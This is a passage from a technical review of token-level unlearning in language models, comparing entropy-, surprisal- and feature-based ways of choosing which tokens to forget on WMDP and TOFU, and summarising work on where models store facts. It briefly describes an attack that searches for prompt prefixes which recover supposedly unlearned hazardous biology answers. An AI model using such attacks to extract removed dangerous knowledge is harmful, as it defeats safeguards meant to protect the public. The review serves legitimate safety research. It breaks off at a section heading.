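*ALTER* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption about entropy. It reports that high-entropy tokens in WMDP text are mostly connecting words such as "however" and "therefore", while low-entropy tokens carry the subject matter. Wang, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. But the evidence for WMDP text consists of word clouds, not labelled tokens, so it doesn't show how well low entropy would locate the subject matter.

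ALTER leaves the model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains small additional matrices, a technique called LoRA. Ordinary LoRA adds the product of two matrices, $B$ and $A$. ALTER shares one $A$ among several $B$ matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Big(B_{\text{retain}} + \sum_{d} \omega_d B_d\Big)A.$$

Each matrix $B_d$ handles one part of the forget set, and $\omega_d$ sets how much that matrix contributes. High-entropy tokens train the shared matrix $A$, which is meant to preserve general language, while low-entropy tokens train the $B$ matrices, where the forgetting takes place. The forgetting loss lowers the actual token's probability and raises the next-best candidate's.

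The results for Llama3-8B show how much each part of the design contributes:

| Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 28.7 | 32.1 | 39.6 |
| One $A$ with several $B$ matrices | 25.7 | 28.8 | 55.3 |
| ALTER, which adds the entropy rule | 24.4 | 25.6 | 57.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the arrangement of the matrices, which saved almost 16 points on MMLU. The last step added another 2.5 points on MMLU and lowered the WMDP scores by 1.3 and 3.2 points. Results on Zephyr-7B were similar. Even this last step doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because ALTER also adds a component that routes tokens to different matrices and a penalty that protects $A$.

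Koh and colleagues concentrate forgetting on high-entropy tokens, while Chen and colleagues concentrate it on low-entropy tokens. Both report better WMDP results than their own baselines, so a WMDP score can't show which tokens contain the knowledge.

### Thirty articles, or only their keywords

The choice of tokens may matter little on WMDP because unlearning there requires so little of the forget set. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, repeated unlearning on Zephyr-7B with random samples of the forget documents. The usual biology forget set has 600 articles, so a 5% sample has 30.

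With RMU, the full set lowered biology accuracy from 64.7% to 30.5%. Random 5% samples lowered it to 28.0% on average and left MMLU accuracy at 56.7%, compared with 57.5% for the full set. The small samples needed 20 passes instead of one, so the model processed about as much text in total. Results were similar with NPO and for cybersecurity.

Pal and colleagues also tried selecting articles by methods other than random sampling. One method, based on surprisal, averages the log-probabilities of the 40% of tokens in each article to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It then picks the articles with the highest averages, which the model has probably memorised best. With RMU, a 5% sample chosen this way lowered accuracy to 30.5%, slightly worse than a random sample. None of the methods was consistently better than random selection.

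In these repetitions, which used five random samples of the same size, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.8 points in biology and 0.7 to 4.2 points in cybersecurity. Many of the improvements that Wu and Zhou report from token selection are no larger. Their methods all used the same forget set, so this source of variation doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows how easily WMDP scores move by a point or two.

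To explain why so few articles are enough, Pal and colleagues extracted the keywords from each sample, deleted every other word, and ran RMU on what was left for 300 passes. The keywords are a small part of the text but produced most of the drop in biology accuracy, which seems to support token selection.

However, Pal and colleagues chose the keywords by topic rather than by uncertainty, using OpenAI's o1 model to mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease. The experiment also differs from token weighting, in which the model still reads the whole sentence. RMU can work without sentences because it changes activations instead of next-token predictions.

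A list of keywords contains no instructions and omits the order of steps, the conditions and most of the links between terms, yet unlearning on it still lowered the score most of the way. This suggests that a model can do badly on WMDP only because it no longer handles the topic's vocabulary properly. Pal and colleagues draw the related conclusion that the forget sets are very redundant and may make unlearning look easier than it is.

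### Larger gains on TOFU

Token selection has clearer effects on TOFU, where the knowledge is easier to locate. When Koh and colleagues made a 1-billion-parameter model forget 20 authors, entropy weighting reached a forget quality of about 0.32, above the passing threshold of 0.05, while plain gradient ascent reached 0.002. Model utility fell by 3.5% with entropy weights and by 4.3% without them.

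Only entropy weighting and NPO passed this threshold on both the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models. On the older Llama-2-7B, entropy weighting failed with a forget quality of 0.01, while NPO passed with 0.47.

Koh and colleagues also measured how probable the knowledge tokens still were. In the 1-billion-parameter model, entropy weighting lowered their average probability to 0.415, the same as in the model that was never trained on the authors. Plain gradient ascent left it at 0.578. Only the averages match, so individual facts could still be more or less probable than they should be.

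Wu and Zhou measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer word for word from a short opening. They wanted low scores for the forgotten authors and high scores for the others. With plain gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, selecting 20% of the tokens lowered the score from 0.163 to 0.072 for the forgotten authors and raised it from 0.418 to 0.630 for the others. With the same method on the chat version of the model, the same change lowered accuracy on WMDP biology only from 42.2% to 42.1%.

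The 20% figure came from testing different shares of tokens on TOFU with weighted gradient ascent. The test used Llama-2-7B according to the paper's text, but Qwen-3-8B according to the figure caption. Selecting 10% of the tokens missed some of the knowledge. Selecting 60% lowered the score for the retained authors to about 0.63 and raised the score for the forgotten authors to about 0.13. Varying the weight on entropy between 10% and 60% made little difference. The weight was never set to zero, so the test doesn't show whether entropy is needed.

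The best share of tokens to select probably depends on how much of the text carries the targeted knowledge. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, found that labelled tokens made up 25% to 28% of TOFU answers on average. A selector that always takes 20% of tokens suits such answers, but in a document where only 5% carry the targeted knowledge, at least three quarters of its choices would be wrong.

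Some TOFU answers contain no knowledge, such as the answer that there is no public information on whether an author is working on new books. Koh and colleagues' weights always add up to the length of the answer, and Wu and Zhou's selector always picks the same share of its tokens. Both methods therefore apply their full update to the ordinary words of such an answer.

Zhai and colleagues' own method, PALU, uses entropy as the aim of training instead of as a locator. A language model first marks the sensitive spans, following Zhou and colleagues' procedure. PALU then acts only on the first three tokens of each span, ignores the rest of the span, and holds the surrounding tokens close to the original model's predictions. At each targeted position, it takes the $K$ candidates with the highest raw scores $z_i$ and pulls them all towards one value $c$:

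$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(z_i - c)^2.$$

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct token but doesn't control which token replaces it. If a token's probability drops from $p_t$ to zero and the differences between the other tokens' logits stay the same, the runner-up's probability rises from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p_t)$. For example, if a model gives "Optometrist" a probability of 0.9 and "optician" 0.08, removing "Optometrist" raises "optician" to 0.8, and the model still reveals nearly the same fact.

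Unlike Wu and Zhou's main comparison, this study includes a random control. With Llama-2-7B and ten forgotten authors, it gave these results:

| Tokens that PALU acted on | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Three random tokens | 0.11 | 0.603 |
| All tokens | 0.63 | 0.609 |
| First three tokens of each span | 0.71 | 0.624 |

Position clearly matters for utility, which was 0.628 before unlearning. The forget-quality figures are harder to interpret because even choosing tokens at random passed the 0.05 threshold. Pal and colleagues point out that this measure distinguishes methods poorly above 0.1. On the larger Llama-2-13B, acting on all the tokens gave a slightly higher forget quality than acting on the first three (0.58 against 0.50). The result supports the idea that interrupting the start of a fact can be enough. It doesn't show that uncertainty can be used to find where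 the fact starts, since PALU gets its spans from labels.

### Tokens a model can afford to forget

*Learning What to Forget* replaces uncertainty with a different criterion: a token is worth targeting if the model can forget it without getting worse at what it should retain. Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss on the retain set for a model with weights $\theta$, and $R^*$ the lowest value it can take. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the forgetting loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ its lowest possible value. The retain conflict of a set of tokens $A$ is

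$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta \Big[R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i \in A}\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big)\Big].$$

If $\kappa(A)$ is close to zero, some setting of the weights forgets every token in $A$ and still does as well as possible on the retain set. If it is large, no setting does both well. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's parents, a model should be able to forget "Optometrist" with little effect on its retain-set performance, but forgetting "was an" should do more harm because those words appear throughout the retain set.

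The separation assumption is that the tokens divide cleanly into a forget-specific set $F$ and a structural set $S$:

$$\kappa(F) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \kappa(\{i\}) \ge \varepsilon + \delta \ \text{ for every } i \in S,$$

with $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta > 0$. All the forget-specific tokens together must conflict less with the retain set than any one structural token does.

Under this assumption, a developer doesn't need labels. Suppose an optimiser chooses the model's weights and a fixed number of tokens to forget, at most $|F|$. If it chooses only tokens from $F$, the conflict is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding tokens to a set never lowers its conflict, so any choice that includes a structural token has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon + \delta$. The best solution therefore contains no structural tokens.

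The assumption may fail for a very flexible model. The forgetting loss depends on context, so such a model could stop writing "in the genre of" after Carmen Montenegro's name and keep writing it everywhere else. The phrase would then cause almost no conflict, even though it is structural. The criterion relies on changes in one context spreading to others, which happens in real networks but is hard to predict.

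Calculating the conflict of each token would require optimising the whole model once per token. The practical method, ATWU, learns a score from the model's internal activations instead. If $h_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$, the score is

$$g_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i),$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. All tokens start at 0.5. Training then alternates between updating the model with the current scores and updating the scores with the model held fixed. Extra terms push each score towards 0 or 1 and keep the average near a chosen budget.

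The retain set affects the scores indirectly. The scorer gives higher scores to tokens whose forgetting loss is already low, which means the model has forgotten them. Training on the retain set keeps pushing the probabilities of structural tokens back towards their old values, so their forgetting loss tends to stay higher and their scores fall.

### Perfect labels with two different losses

ATWU also uses a different forgetting loss. The loss in plain gradient ascent, $\log p$ for a token of probability $p$, has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing down a token that the model has already forgotten. The saturated loss multiplies $\log p$ by a power of $p$:

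$$\ell = p^{\beta}\log p.$$

Weighted gradient ascent uses the loss $p^\beta \log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a token. As the token becomes improbable, the factor $p^\beta$ shrinks and the pressure on the token fades. With natural logarithms, the loss is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, where it equals $-1/(e\beta)$. For $\beta = 1$, that probability is about 0.37.

*Learning What to Forget* tested combinations of labels and losses on a 1-billion-parameter model that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers to several rewordings of each question, with and without related examples in the prompt, and only the most revealing answer counted. The net score is the percentage fall in this grade on the forgotten authors minus the percentage fall in the average grade on the retained ones, so a perfect score is 100.

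| How the method chose tokens | Plain gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | not reported | 41.5 |
| Entropy | 39.4 | not tested |
| Weight that rises with surprisal | not tested | 60.7 |
| ATWU's learned scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues' labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

With plain gradient ascent, finding the right tokens hardly helped. Perfect labels scored 39.5, slightly less than the saturated loss with no selection. Entropy weighting scored almost the same as perfect labels, although its ranking of the tokens is far from perfect. ATWU did worst, even though its token scores match the labels better than entropy does.

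The loss weights suggest a possible explanation. Tuning gave entropy-weighted gradient ascent a forgetting weight of 0.033 and a retaining weight of 1.31, compared with 1.16 and 0.79 for the saturated loss without selection. A loss that never levels off may need a small forgetting weight to avoid damaging the model, and it then removes too little knowledge, however well a developer selects the tokens.

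Token selection mattered a great deal with the saturated loss, where perfect labels raised the score from 41.5 to 86.2. Yang and colleagues' surprisal-based method, SatImp, reached 60.7, achieving 43% of that improvement. This is the best published evidence that surprisal can help remove knowledge, and it shows how much a better way to select tokens could add. With the standard saturated loss, ATWU's learned token scores gave about the same result as surprisal. ATWU reached 78.1 only when it also used the learned score in the exponent $\beta$, which softens the update on tokens whose status is uncertain.

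ChatGPT produced the labels, so they are perfect only by the benchmark's own definition. Each result also comes from a single run, and the researchers tuned the methods separately. But a gap of more than 40 points is unlikely to be noise.

Results on real people also depend heavily on the loss. RWKU is a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget public figures it learned about in ordinary training. The researchers had Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, forget ten of them. Adding learned token scores raised the net score for every loss they tried:

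| Forgetting loss | Without token scores | With token scores |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals | 0 | 6.4 |
| NPO | 8.5 | 18.9 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 22.1 | 37.8 |
| Saturated loss | 51.9 | 58.7 |

Token selection added 6 to 16 points, while the choice of loss made a difference of about 52 points whether or not the method used token scores.

Some methods do well without selecting tokens. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter model, RMU scored 85.9, compared with 91.7 for ATWU. RMU had looked much weaker in earlier papers, and the researchers attribute its better result to more thorough tuning. Differences in tuning could also partly explain the small gaps between methods in other studies.

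### What a low score can hide

A model can reach 25% on WMDP because it has lost the dangerous knowledge or because it no longer works. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain gradient ascent lowered Llama3-8B to 23.3% on biology, about the same as ALTER's 24.4%. But it also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy to 24.8%, and GPT-4o rated the model's writing the least fluent in the comparison. MMLU scores reveal a total collapse like this but may miss narrower damage. Pal and colleagues' unlearned models produced nonsense when asked to continue passages from the forget set, whether the unlearning had used the full set, a small sample or only keywords.

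A model can also score low while the knowledge is still in its weights. Pal and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make the model answer correctly when placed before a question. With these strings, biology accuracy rose from 30.5% to 52.3% after unlearning on the full set, and from 28.0% to 48.7% after unlearning on 5% of it. The original model scored 64.7%. Since the attack changed only the prompt, much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Koh and colleagues and Wu and Zhou report no such attack on their WMDP models, so their lower scores may partly come from hiding the knowledge better rather than removing more of it.

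Tests of exact wording have a similar weakness. Extraction strength can fall to zero if a model gets only the last token of an answer wrong. In *Learning What to Forget*, a method that targets nouns almost matched ATWU on the gap in extraction strength between retained and forgotten authors, 0.712 against 0.717. But when the judge model graded answers to reworded questions, the noun method scored 35.4 and ATWU 78.1.

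Unlearned knowledge also often returns after further training, even on unrelated material.

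## Where models store and recall facts

Token-level unlearning selects words in a text, but the knowledge it targets is stored in a model's weights. If models recalled facts at the words where they are uncertain, that would be a good reason to use a model's uncertainty to select words.

The location of a fact can mean its position in the text, such as the word "Seattle" in a sentence about the Space Needle. It can also mean the layers and weights that the model uses to recall the fact, or the training passages and tokens from which the model learned it. Surprisal and entropy directly describe only positions in the text.

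### Tracing a fact through a model

These language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each token has an activation, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a component called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately. The model predicts the next token from the current token's final activation. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the probability of "Seattle" therefore comes from the final activation at "of".

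Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing to find which activations matter for recalling a fact. It requires three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt up to "of", and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
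3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. They repeat this for every token and layer.

The effect of an activation is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Its surprisal rises from about 0.1 to 10 bits.

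Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls 1,000 facts. They added noise to the subject of each prompt, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the subject's last token, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which was unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention.

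The tokenizer in Hase and colleagues' example splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the important token is "le":

| Token | What the model does there | What the token's surprisal measures |
|---|---|---|
| "le" | gathers information about the Space Needle | how predictable "le" was after "The Space Need" |
| "of" | produces the prediction "Seattle" | how predictable "of" was after "in the city" |
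| "Seattle" | reads the answer, if the text continues | how well the model predicted the answer |

The surprisal of "le" is probably close to zero, since few other tokens could follow "The Space Need". An annotator might also label it structural, because it only completes the subject's name. A surprisal-based locator would therefore ignore a token where the model does much of its recall.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that the random noise used in causal tracing puts a model in a state it never encountered in training, which could produce misleading results. Restoring several neighbouring layers at once, as many tracing studies do, may also exaggerate the peaks. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns with different noise settings, but stronger support for these patterns comes from studies that used other interventions.

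### Recall in stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked information instead of restoring it. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each. When they stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

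Geva and colleagues describe recall as a process with three stages, based on these and other experiments. First, the early MLPs add many associations to the activation at the subject's last token. The researchers converted this activation into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, on average, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off the early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

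Next, information about the relation, such as "is in the city of", reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention then uses this information to pick out the right association from the subject's activation. In 68% of cases, the model's final answer was the top word in at least one attention update at the last token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention was selecting it rather than copying the top word.

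A model that reads "The Space Needle" begins to gather facts about the tower's location, height and history before the text indicates which of them it will mention. Entropy at that point doesn't measure this, because it reflects only uncertainty about the next word, which is probably "is" or "was". Because the model gathers many facts at the subject, changing its computation there to edit one fact could also alter others that it should keep. When Meng and colleagues edited facts at this token, they added a penalty to preserve the model's general description of the subject.

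The subject's position is also important in newer models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found the earliest layer after which the subject's activations needed no further processing for the model to answer correctly. On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Replacing the subject's activations with another subject's from that layer on stopped the model from answering correctly in more than 99% of cases.

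The layers involved are much less definite. Hochman and colleagues looked for a minimal set of layers that could process the subject and still produce the answer. For a prompt about Angela Merkel, for example, they replaced the activations at all other layers with those from a prompt about Bill Gates. The minimal sets usually contained several layers, and 33% of them in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. In about 80% of cases, a different set of layers could also produce the answer. These alternatives were longer and used deeper layers, and it is unclear whether the models ever use them when no activations are replaced.

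Other recent studies also disagree about where a network stores facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes MLPs as a place where facts are stored, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that attention mattered more in Qwen-type models. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model can use different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in early layers that respond to particular people or places. Suppressing such a neuron made Qwen2.5-7B lose access to facts about that person or place, but the evidence was weaker in the six other models tested.

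### Signs of correctness at the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether a model's answer was right. They focused on exact answer tokens, whose change would alter whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". These tokens are close to what annotators label as knowledge in TOFU.

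They compared scores based on the model's output with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its internal activations. The table shows results for trivia questions. Here, AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one.

| Score | Mistral 7B: usual position | Exact answer | Llama 3 8B: usual position | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output score | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
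| Lowest output score | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The output scores usually cover the whole response, and the probe usually uses the last token. All three methods worked better at the exact answer. The probe's signal was also fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the model began its response and peaked again at the exact answer.

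A model's confidence is most informative at the words that carry the fact, but the second row suggests that uncertainty is not a reliable way to find those words. Restricting the search for the lowest-scoring token to the exact answer improved the result from 0.63 to 0.75. The restriction would have made no difference if that token had always been part of the exact answer, so the lowest score was often somewhere else. Orgad and colleagues had another language model extract the exact answers before they measured confidence.

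The pattern also varies by task. On a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns, using the lowest output score from just the exact answer lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.53, while the probe at the exact answer reached 0.92. Probes trained on one kind of task generally failed on tasks that required different skills. All these scores indicate whether an answer is right, not whether it contains knowledge a developer wants to remove.

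### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to design an editing method called ROME. It changes one MLP matrix so that, for example, the model outputs that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored its facts.

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing could predict the best layer to edit for each fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects.

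ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and other kinds of edit, including one that erased a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. In these tests, layer choice explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

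These results concern layers, not words. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, and ROME also works better there, on average, than at other tokens. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, which is a different question from where an edit would work best. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the two locations can differ because, if recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by disrupting any necessary one, even if the fact is not stored there.

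A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthened this objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

For unlearning, it also matters whether someone can recover the fact later. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for editing the early stage, where MLPs look up facts about the subject, instead of the later stage, where the model extracts an answer. If the facts remain in the subject's activation, an attacker may find another way to extract them.

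In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where models stored facts to test whether knowing the location helps remove them. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods seemed to work when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient method restricted to the right weights removed the details and resisted these attacks.

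Where a network stores a fact can therefore matter a great deal, even though causal tracing is a poor guide to the location. But ordinary training doesn't confine facts to a known set of weights, and the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found suggest there may be no compact set to find.

### Which training tokens teach a fact

Influence functions, which Ruis and colleagues used to rank whole documents, can also divide a document's influence among its tokens. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The training loss is a sum over tokens, so its gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights, is also a sum. If $r_t$ is the gradient from token $t$ of a training passage and $q$ is the gradient of the answer's surprisal, then

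$$\text{influence} \approx \sum_t q^\top M^{-1} r_t,$$

where $M$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. A token has positive influence if learning to predict it would also make the answer more probable.

Influence can vary sharply within a passage. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", one influential passage described George Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations. The tokens highlighted as influential often came just before "George", since the model predicts each token from the one before it. Grosse and colleagues caution that a token's share of the influence also reflects the surrounding passage, so it doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token. They could learn little from whether a token's influence was positive or negative. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) defines per-token influence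 differently and reports different results.

Surprisal affects these calculations directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that the gradient of the ordinary loss contains $1-p$, the factor that also weakens gradient ascent on tokens with a high probability $p$:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

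Once a model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it may seem to have had almost no influence. Using the negative log-odds as the loss removes the factor that causes this.

To test this, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They then tried to find the documents that had taught each fact. In one test, 50 documents stated each fact, and other documents imitated the wording of the question without answering it. The table shows the share of the right documents that a simple gradient comparison found:

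| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens in a document | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The evidence was concentrated in a few tokens, which supports the idea that some tokens matter much more than others. But the method found those tokens best after the researchers removed a factor that favours high-surprisal tokens, and a locator that uses the trained model's surprisal favours the same ones. The facts were artificial and each document stated them plainly, so the evidence may be less concentrated in ordinary text.

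In ordinary text, a passage can make a model more likely to recall a fact without stating that fact. Grosse and colleagues looked for passages that made a model more likely to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". When they counted only influence through the middle third of the layers, the top passage discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income, but never named the index. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found a similar mismatch between the passages that state a fact and those that most affect the model's answer. The mismatch shrank as models improved but did not disappear.

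A passage can also state a fact but have little influence on how a model answers a question about it. Grosse and colleagues invented Zorald Pfaff, first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Sentences that gave his office before his name strongly influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that began with his name had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made almost no difference. Yet a name usually has higher surprisal when it comes first, as in the "Canberra" example, so the model would have learned less about who held the office from the sentence with the more surprising name. But influence functions only estimate the effect of small changes to a trained model, so they may miss other ways models learn such connections.

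### What uncertainty can locate

The model gathers information at "le" and a locator measures surprisal at "Seattle", but this gap isn't necessarily a problem for token weighting. When an unlearning method lowers the probability of "Seattle", the gradient passes back through the whole prompt and changes weights that the model used at "le". A token weight determines which predictions the update makes worse, but it doesn't determine which computations change. A locator therefore only has to find the words that state the fact. Tracing studies don't show that those words have high surprisal, because Geva, Hase, Hochman and their colleagues all studied facts that the models already completed correctly, and the words that complete such facts tend to have low surprisal.

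The gap matters more for methods such as RMU, which directly change the activations at selected tokens. Applying RMU only at high-surprisal tokens would probably skip many tokens where the model gathers facts about a subject. Wu and Zhou's selector improved RMU, but it relied mainly on masking. There seems to be no published comparison of causal effects and uncertainty at the same tokens.

Surprisal doesn't show where in the network a model stores or recalls a fact, because it is computed only from the final output. A model could reach the same probability through different layers. After unlearning, high surprisal at "Seattle" could mean that the fact is gone, or that the update blocked one route and left another available. A remaining route may be one reason Pal and colleagues could recover so many answers by changing only the prompt.

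Uncertainty is more clearly connected to learning, because the factor $1-p$ means that a token tends to change the weights most while the model still assigns it a low probability. This is another reason to expect surprisal to be more useful for filtering before training than for unlearning afterwards. But even a filter that found every statement about how economists measure inflation would miss the passage on consumer confidence, and training on that passage also made "the Consumer Price Index" a more likely answer.

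## Choosing tokens by what a model represents

Uncertainty scores measure how hard a token is to predict. A developer can instead choose tokens by subject, using a model's internal activations to judge what the text is about at each point. Rathi and Radford ran the most detailed test of this approach, trying to keep medicine out of a model's training while leaving biology in.

They first had to decide what counts as medicine. Their definition mostly follows the topics in the medical exams they used as tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, medical devices, virology and neurology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

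### Labels from a model's features

To label tokens without human annotators, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder. The numbers in a model's activation are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token, $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and $f_j \ge 0$ is how active that feature is. At any one token, nearly all the $f_j$ are zero. Many features respond to something a person can describe, such as references to health.

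The researchers took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had a set $M$ of 600 medical features. They then labelled tokens in two steps:

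1. A token $t$ is medical if at least two medical features are at least four standard deviations above their mean activation:

$$\big|\{\,j \in M : f_j(t) \ge \mu_j + 4\sigma_j\,\}\big| \ge 2.$$

2. A token next to a medical token is also medical if at least one medical feature is active on it at all. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.

The first step requires two features because a broad health feature can also respond to biochemistry, which they wanted to keep. The second step extends keywords into phrases. For example, in "insert the catheter", only "catheter" might pass the first step. If a medical feature is weakly active on "the", the second step adds that word and can then add "insert".

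Phrases suit instructions better than keywords. But a phrase ends at the first token on which no medical feature is active, so a critical condition stated in plain words could still go unlabelled. Rathi and Radford chose the cutoffs mostly by inspecting the results and describe the labels as noisy.

### A probe that uses context on both sides

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a probe on a smaller model's activations. They used 8.2 million tokens, half medical and half non-medical.

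The word "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, and which one is meant may only become clear later in the sentence. An ordinary language model computes its activation at "virus" without using the words that follow. The researchers therefore trained two small models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left, and gave the probe the activations of both.

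They scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Model that supplied the activations | F1 on test documents |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| New 65-million-parameter model trained to fill in hidden words | 0.834 |
| Two 61-million-parameter models reading in opposite directions | 0.880 |
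| Larger pair (the 224-million-parameter version), trained on extra medical text | 0.894 |

The final probe disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. If this figure and the F1 score describe the same test set, about half of its tokens were medical. Precision would be lower in ordinary text, where medical tokens are rarer. If the probe mislabels 11% of medical tokens and 11% of other tokens, then in a text of 1,000 tokens with 100 medical ones, it would find 89 of the medical tokens and wrongly flag 99 others, for a precision of 47%.

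That is still far better than the 12% that surprisal achieved at about the same recall in the earlier illustration. But the probe had an easier task, because recognising medical language is simpler than finding the words that answer a particular question, and the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels.

### What the filtered models failed to learn

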